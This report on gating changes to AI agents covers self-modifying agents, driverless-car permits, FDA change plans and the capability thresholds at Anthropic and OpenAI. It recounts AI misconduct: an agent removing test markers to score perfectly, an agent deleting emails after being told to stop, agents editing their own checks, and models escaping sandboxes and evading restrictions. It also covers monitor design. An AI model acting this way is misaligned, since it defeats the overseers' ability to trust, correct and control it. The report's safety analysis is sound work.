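In the second case, the same change can raise a score and weaken safety. The tuned workflow made three attempts at each task and had a model pick the best answer, which is a sensible way to write better code. When the request was harmful, though, the model tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. If the workflow solved more coding tasks, a statistical gate on coding performance would have correctly certified it despite the weaker safety.

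The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, so a safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The collapse came shortly after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned to connect refunds with good ratings.

### What a second gate adds and costs

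An owner can require a candidate to pass safety tests as well as task tests. A short test can catch a large drop in the refusal rate. An agent that refuses only 54.4% of harmful requests has less than one chance in a thousand of refusing at least 18 out of 20. Small drops take far more requests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% to 97%, at the usual 5% significance level, an owner would need about 600 requests for each version. Testing all 80 candidates in a run like Zhang and colleagues' would take about 48,000 requests. It would make sense to give every candidate the short test and only the finalists the long one.

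The owner also has to choose which version of the agent to compare each candidate with. If each candidate is compared only with its parent and may lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, twenty acceptable changes could take the rate from 99% to 79%. Wu and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues studied this gradual decline in medical prediction models in 2021, under the name "bio-creep". Comparing each candidate with the original agent as well as its parent prevents the losses from adding up unnoticed.

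Human review can catch problems that tests miss. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of working agents but needs the user's approval before it deploys a new version. A person who reads the code can notice that the new version removes the markers a test relies on, which would have cast suspicion on node 114's perfect score. But the tuned workflow looked harmless on paper, and a reviewer would probably have approved it. Safety tests would have caught it, so an owner has good reason to use both safety tests and human review.

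The time needed to review an agent's changes depends on how often it makes them. Zhang and colleagues' run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 80 versions, the review would take 20 hours, which is manageable for a research project. An agent that revised its memory after every task would give any reviewer the same approval fatigue that permission prompts cause. One compromise is to let small changes take effect provisionally. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), rules that an agent writes for itself become permanent only after replayed cases or a trial support them.

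These gates all fail if the agent can rewrite them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Counting all three changes as "self-improvement" would obscure the loss of control. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping the tests and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox, and never giving a new version wider access than its parent. Larsen and Moghaddam similarly prevent their agents from editing trust levels.

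An owner can easily restore an earlier version of an agent if they have kept it, and the archive in Zhang and colleagues' design keeps earlier versions automatically. But as *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* points out, a rollback covers only the effects its designers planned for. Restoring the refund agent's old code, for example, doesn't recover money that has already left the company's account.

### Limits written into the model's own conduct

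Developers also try to train models not to take powers they don't need. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, or influence its own training in ways that the people responsible for it would forbid. In the same document, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the model from pursuing computing power, data or credentials as goals of its own. Under the same spec, a model working on a longer task should stay within an agreed scope, which covers the tools it may use, the side effects it may cause and when it must check back.

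Such instructions can cover situations that no designer foresaw. A permission rule written for a known tool doesn't cover a new one, but a model that has learned to take only what a task requires may decline to install it. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with malicious projects, a simple instruction raised refusals from 7.28% to 69.0%.

It also shows that instructing an agent can't guarantee that it will comply. Node 114 removed the markers even though Zhang and colleagues had told the agents to leave them alone. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Withholding the credential it needed to delete messages would have prevented this, however it interpreted her instruction.

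An agent that modifies itself may also alter the conduct its developer trained into it. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself, even when that data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own data. Keeping the model fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the agent can still become less safe. In the memory experiment, the agent's refusal rate fell by 45 points without any change to the model.

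## Driverless-car permits and pre-approved changes to medical software

The owner of a coding agent can loosen any gate described so far, but a company that runs driverless cars in California or sells medical software in the United States faces gates that only a regulator can loosen. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides again each time a company wants to put its cars on a new kind of road. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve a set of changes to a product in advance.

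### Three permits and a second regulator

A driverless-car company in California needs three DMV permits in turn. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* sets the conditions for testing, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* sets those for commercial use. Both are part of a set of rules finalized on April 28, 2026.

| Permit | What the company may do | Main evidence for entry |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Drive on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat, without charging passengers | Tests under controlled conditions, and a safety case |
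| Driverless testing | Drive with nobody in the driver's seat, still without charging | 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver, and a safety case |
| Deployment | Operate outside a testing programme, including commercially | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, a safety case, and a year's records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars |

The miles must cover the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours the company designed the car for. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, of which up to 400,000 can come from other states. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test self-driving heavy trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

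A company that reaches the mileage must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough for the stated use. The safety case has to cover equipment faults, the limits of the driving system, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV can consult outside experts, and it approves deployment only if the company's testing convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". This process relies much more on judgement than the numerical promotion rules for office agents do.

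In March 2025, California allowed 30 companies to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver and six to test without one, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). Only Mercedes-Benz, Nuro and Waymo had reached the top tier, deployment, and their permits differed widely. Mercedes-Benz, whose system still needs a person in the driver's seat, could use it on certain highways in daytime at up to 40 mph. Waymo's cars could drive at any hour and any speed, in rain and fog, across large parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles County.

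To carry paying passengers, a company needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport, as well as one from the DMV. The Commission issues pilot and deployment permits, each for cars with or without a driver, and a company can charge for driverless rides only with a driverless deployment permit. It must first submit a passenger safety plan. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, a company can't get the Commission's permits without the DMV's. The DMV's new rules leave the Commission's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Paid driverless rides therefore need approval from two separate bodies, much as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that computer systems require two keys held by different parties.

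Companies sometimes add steps of their own before opening a service to the public. Zoox, whose car has no steering wheel, began service in Santa Monica in November 2026 with only its employees and their friends and families as passengers. It plans to open a public waiting list next year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

### The weakness of a mileage minimum

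California is the only state to require a set number of test miles. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites research that casts doubt on this approach, because driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

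The calculation for an agent's clean deployments gives a similar answer for driverless cars. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death, which is 5,000 times the DMV's minimum. Together, all the companies with testing permits drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that pace, they would need nearly 28 years to drive 250 million miles.

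Still, 50,000 miles of driving can show how often common events happen. A car that brakes hard once every 1,000 miles will do so about 50 times, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. That much driving can also show that a car is plainly not ready.

The choice of which events to report also matters. Until this year, companies reported "disengagements", occasions when a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. A less watchful driver makes the car look better on this measure, the same flaw as with a correction rate in an office. The new rules replace it with reports of system failures, stranded cars and hard braking. Nobody has to decide whether a braking event is worth reporting, because the definition is numerical. The DMV's proposal defined it as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for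 at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

### Changes that reopen the gate

A deployment permit has no expiry date, but the company needs the DMV's approval before it makes any of these changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
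- different days or hours of operation

For most cars, the company must first drive 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. Ten cars that each cover 100 miles a day would reach that total in 25 days. The review could easily take longer, because the DMV has 30 business days to check whether the application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections. For cars without a driver, it must also wait 30 days after notifying the public.

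A new version of the driving software isn't on the list unless it involves one of these changes. The DMV controls where and when the cars drive but mostly lets the company choose the software that drives them. Companies can therefore fix faults quickly, and the rules require them to promise updates that improve safety. But an update can also introduce a fault, and the 50,000 miles a company drove to get its permit are evidence about older software.

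### Cruise and the missing part of the video

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, tested how well California can withdraw a permission already in use. On August 10, 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars obstructed firefighters. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, said the Commission didn't yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

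On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, effective immediately. It said the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed its officials on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting.

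Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. But the firm also found that Cruise's staff had relied on the video and never told the officials about the dragging.

After the quick withdrawal of its permits, Cruise could no longer run driverless cars in California, and two days later it stopped running them in the rest of the country. It never got the permits back. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists a Cruise passenger permit as suspended.

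Finding out what had happened was the slow part. Cruise kept its driverless permits for 22 days after the collision, and for part of that time the DMV didn't know the most important fact. The DMV was relying on the company's account, much as an owner might rely on an AI agent's report of its own work.

The current rules address this only in part. California's DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and after 30 days' notice if it fails to answer a request for information. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a danger of injury. These notices give the DMV evidence from someone outside the company.

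The rules also require each car to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum would not have covered the dragging, which happened after the impact. A longer minimum wouldn't have helped, because Cruise already had the recording and the DMV would have needed the original file on the first day.

### How Waymo's service grew and then shrank

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, got the same approval as Cruise in August 2023 and kept it. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives most of the later dates:

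| Date | Change in California |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Paid driverless rides allowed throughout San Francisco |
| March 2025 | DMV approval covers parts of four counties, including Los Angeles |
| November 2025 | Freeway rides begin |
| May 2026 | Waymo pauses freeway rides after cars enter construction zones |
| July 2026 | Freeway rides resume |
| August 2026 | Service area grows across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego |
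| November 11, 2026 | DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from all freeways |

By then Waymo had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes two incidents that preceded the ban. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV imposed the ban five days after the second incident, finding an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars kept entering places where people were at work.

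The DMV used a narrower power than it had used against Cruise. Its rules allow it to limit a company's fleet size, area, road types, weather or hours, or to require a person in the car. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. Waymo's service on ordinary streets continues. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which in effect moves it back to the first tier there. A regulator can use a partial withdrawal like this sooner because it doesn't have to shut down a whole service over one weakness.

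The DMV's rules also let a local official withdraw permission much faster and for a shorter time. In an emergency, the official can close an area to driverless cars, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

Waymo's general safety record looks good. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven cars. These are Waymo's own figures, but the Los Angeles Times also found, from federal data, that its crashes per million miles are falling. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of California's 572 driverless-car crashes in 2026, up to November 19. This count alone is weak evidence about safety, because it isn't adjusted for miles driven and doesn't show who was at fault.

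Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous to a road crew.

Deciding when to restore the permission is harder. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. It resumed freeway rides in July, and by November its cars were entering construction zones again. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that this happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

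The DMV says it will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Its rules require data on how the company fixed the problem but don't specify how much. If the cars had been entering one in every 500 closed zones they met, they would need to avoid entering about 1,500 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and 15,000 to show that it had fallen tenfold. Meeting that many in ordinary driving would take a long time, but Waymo could stage them on a test track or in simulation. Staged tests would provide weaker evidence about real roads but would be far better than waiting for another incident.

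### Approval before the change exists

For medical software, the regulator controls the program itself. A maker normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits AI poorly, because a maker may want to retrain its model whenever it gets better data.

Since December 2022, US law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

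1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspected cases to the top of a radiologist's list. The software finds 90% of bleeds. The company's description lists two changes: retraining on scans from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, and support for scanners from two named manufacturers.

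The protocol requires a test on new scans, including 400 with bleeds, from hospitals that supplied no training data. To pass, a new version must raise fewer false alarms, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds it finds must be at least 87%. The impact assessment warns that software with fewer false alarms may miss small bleeds, and relies on the 87% minimum to limit that risk.

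If the retrained version finds 368 of the 400 bleeds, or 92%, the interval runs from about 89% to 94%, and the company can release it if false alarms have also fallen. If it finds 352, or 88%, the interval starts at about 84% and the company has to keep the old version. The company needs a new authorisation to support a third manufacturer's scanners or to look for blood clots, because the plan doesn't mention either.

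The company sets the pass mark before it sees any results, so it can't lower the mark to suit a disappointing version. The mark also stays the same for every later version, so small losses can't keep adding up. But the company would need new scans for each test.

The FDA's guidance asks makers of medical software to describe their plan for pre-approved changes in the public summary of the authorisation and to tell users about updates. The full protocol and the test results for each update usually remain confidential. A hospital may therefore know that its software can change under a plan but be unable to confirm that the latest version passed its tests.

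### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes foreseen from unforeseen changes. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must go through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

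Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that goes on learning after sale isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

This is a weaker gate than the FDA's. An FDA reviewer has to accept the American plan, including its pass marks, but for most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment itself. Until an authority investigates, the company that wants to make the changes may be the only one that has judged whether its list of foreseen changes is reasonable. It also has an incentive to write the list broadly, since changes on the list don't need a new assessment.

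These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### When a second review is worth the delay

When a regulator approves each change separately, it can examine the finished product, consider what it has learned since the last approval, and catch problems that nobody predicted. Approving changes in advance saves the time these reviews take, but it covers only the changes and risks that someone thought of at the start.

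The delay can hurt patients as well as the company. Suppose the hospitals that use the brain-scan software see 1,000 bleeds a month, and an update would find two more in every hundred. If a new review takes five months, the old version misses 100 bleeds that the update would have found.

But suppose the update is a bad one that finds ten fewer in every hundred, and the hospitals take three months to notice. Releasing it without a review means 300 more missed bleeds. If q is the chance that an update is bad, and a review stops 80% of bad updates, the review prevents more misses than it causes only if

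0.8 × 300 × q > 100 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 29%. An update that has passed the tests in a good plan should be much less likely than that to be bad, so here a second review would probably do more harm than good. The answer changes if a bad update could go unnoticed for years, or if the change is so unfamiliar that nobody knows which tests to set. A driverless car's first trips on freeways are closer to that case.

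A regulator can combine the two methods. California could still require a new approval for each type of road but add a plan for the software that drives on it. Such a plan could have specified how many closed construction zones Waymo's cars had to handle correctly before they returned to freeways in July. The DMV could then have checked the results against a number that Waymo knew in advance.

Changes to a general-purpose AI model are much harder to approve in advance. The maker of brain-scan software can list what retraining is meant to change and test for it, but a developer that trains a larger language model can't list everything the model will be able to do. This is one reason some developers have set voluntary thresholds for dangerous abilities instead of approving particular changes in advance.

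## Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

A capability threshold is an if-then promise by an AI developer. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer holds back deployment, and sometimes further training, until it has put stated safeguards in place. The gate works only if the tests detect the ability when a model has it.

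Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

### Why a test needs a safety margin

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so doubling both compute and algorithmic efficiency counts as a fourfold rise. The three-month limit covered improvements that need little extra compute, such as better tools.

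A model can become dangerous between two tests. Suppose it passes one test but would cross the threshold at three times its current effective compute. The next test comes at four times, so in between, the developer is training a dangerous model under safeguards meant for a safe one. A pass therefore has to mean that the model would stay safe if it grew further. A developer can build in this margin by setting the test's limit on ability well below the dangerous level. Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold margin, which is 1.5 times the fourfold gap between tests.

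The right interval between tests depends on how suddenly abilities appear. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute. If a dangerous ability emerged over a threefold rise, the whole change could fall between two of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's first framework used a shorter interval, with tests at least every twofold rise, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Over a 64-fold rise, that means six rounds of tests, compared with three at Anthropic.

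Anthropic found its own rule hard to follow, and its policy page lists several lapses from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as allowing several attempts and keeping the best. In one field, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it admitted that its methods couldn't predict abilities that far ahead with confidence. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

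How much a model can change in six months depends on the pace of progress. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 uses an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, it triples in six months, well within a sixfold margin. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and a model could exceed the margin before its next test. A testing schedule set in months therefore also needs a trigger based on compute.

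A test may also fail to give a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the work it was given.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

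As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer makes this commitment unconditionally.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused while the others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

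The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its present safeguards on use and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
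| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Having enough access and independence to sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't make a later global catastrophe more likely through sabotage |
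| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test alignment, and pursue ambitious security research | Make a strong argument covering attackers backed by states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

The second row shows the effect of the change most clearly. Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as those it already has for a lesser danger, while recommending that the industry meet a higher standard. It has also committed to following its recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so, but that commitment can lapse if a competitor refuses.

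Other parts of the policy make Anthropic's reasoning easier to inspect. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals, grades its own progress, and explains in Risk Reports why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for these reports. Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

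The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. GovAI, on balance, prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that makes commitments it won't follow. It adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

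Both have a point. The old pledge couldn't force Anthropic to stop, and if the company would have abandoned it under pressure, dropping it makes little difference to what the company does. But if Anthropic had broken the pledge, outsiders could have pointed to that. The new policy lets Anthropic decide to continue past a threshold without breaking a promise, so critics have to argue with its assessment of the risk instead.

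*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), from the research group Forethought, proposes a stricter gate for the last threshold in the table. It treats AI that triples the pace of a developer's software progress as the danger. The developer would have to pause as soon as the pace had doubled, unless strong protections were in place, and a responsible outside organisation would have to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Anthropic's policy requires no pause at this point. One of the two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold is for the pace of AI progress as a whole to double, plausibly because of automation. Outsiders may review Anthropic's report, but the company decides whether to go on.

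### Two levels at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

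OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. It also needs them while developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release it. A model that can break into well-protected computers could do harm from inside the company's research systems.

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Everyone with a formal say in whether OpenAI may proceed therefore works for the company or sits on its board.

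### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back work or a release at least six times in 2026. Several of these cases involved reinforcement learning (RL), a stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

| When | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | Behaviour in use that its tests had missed | Limited access with new monitoring |
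| Summer | RL training of its latest models, for two weeks | A security incident in July, then early test results for GPT-6 Astra | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| August 7 | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Test results | Gradual return as each project met the rules |
| Until August 28 | Its largest planned RL run | The July incident and Astra's results | Restart under new requirements |
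| September 20 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A second security incident | Restart on October 1 |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Still held back on November 18 |

OpenAI describes the first stop in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It withdrew a model that could work alone for very long periods after the model looked for ways around its restrictions during limited internal use. Some of the model's steps looked acceptable one at a time but led to a result that nobody would have approved, a weakness that Hossain and colleagues also found in approval prompts. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to examine.

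OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. A replay only tests a safeguard against failures like those already seen, so evidence about new ones has to come from continued monitoring.

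On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. These steps gave it a safety margin because it didn't wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

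Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week RL pause and the hold on the largest run. Under the new monitoring it described, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone stops a dangerous run. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

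On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials led by experts, Astra also combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser.

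In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for it to release the model. It planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people working on defence. Other users would get a more restricted version. This resembles the DMV's permits, which can allow a car on city streets but not freeways, except that OpenAI set the limits itself.

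In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would have a 36% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and separate classifiers and account checks may also stop an attack, so 36% isn't the rate at which attacks would succeed. OpenAI alone decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

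OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The controls it described that month included a network designed so that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised internet access. On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The August requirements were evidently not sufficient, even if OpenAI had met them in full.

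OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. Without the pause, a model in training might have found the same routes first.

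OpenAI has also built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November safety policy. This greatly shortens the delay between deciding to stop a job and cutting off its output, but the decision may still take most of an hour.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

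OpenAI stopped this release because of the model's conduct, so a gate that tested only for dangerous abilities might have let the model through. The decision was also easier than some. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as a normal product decision because the model wouldn't have been good for users. It is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do if customers wanted a model that its safety staff opposed releasing.

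### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on one of the most capable models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those California requires for driverless cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but OpenAI would apply the method earlier, during training.

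A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model won't cause serious harm outside the research system. Three smaller claims could support it:

1. The model has no route to the internet. The evidence is a series of failed attempts to break out.
2. If it finds a route, monitors will notice. The evidence is the share of planted escapes that the monitors catch.
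3. If they notice, staff or software can stop the run in time. The evidence is a set of timed drills.

This structure makes hidden assumptions easier to find. Suppose the sandbox fails in one run out of 100 and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, a model escapes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. But a model able to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better at hiding from monitors. If the monitors miss half of all escapes, the rate rises to one in 200. A reviewer should therefore ask for the monitors to be tested on models that have already escaped the sandbox.

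OpenAI's proposed contents are similar. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists careful checks that training tasks don't reward cheating, repeated attempts to break out of the sandbox, and monitoring that can pause a run. Developers would keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They would also track whether models recognise tests, and block the run if recognition reaches a set level. That would address one of the main objections to giving AI systems more autonomy on the basis of a good record.

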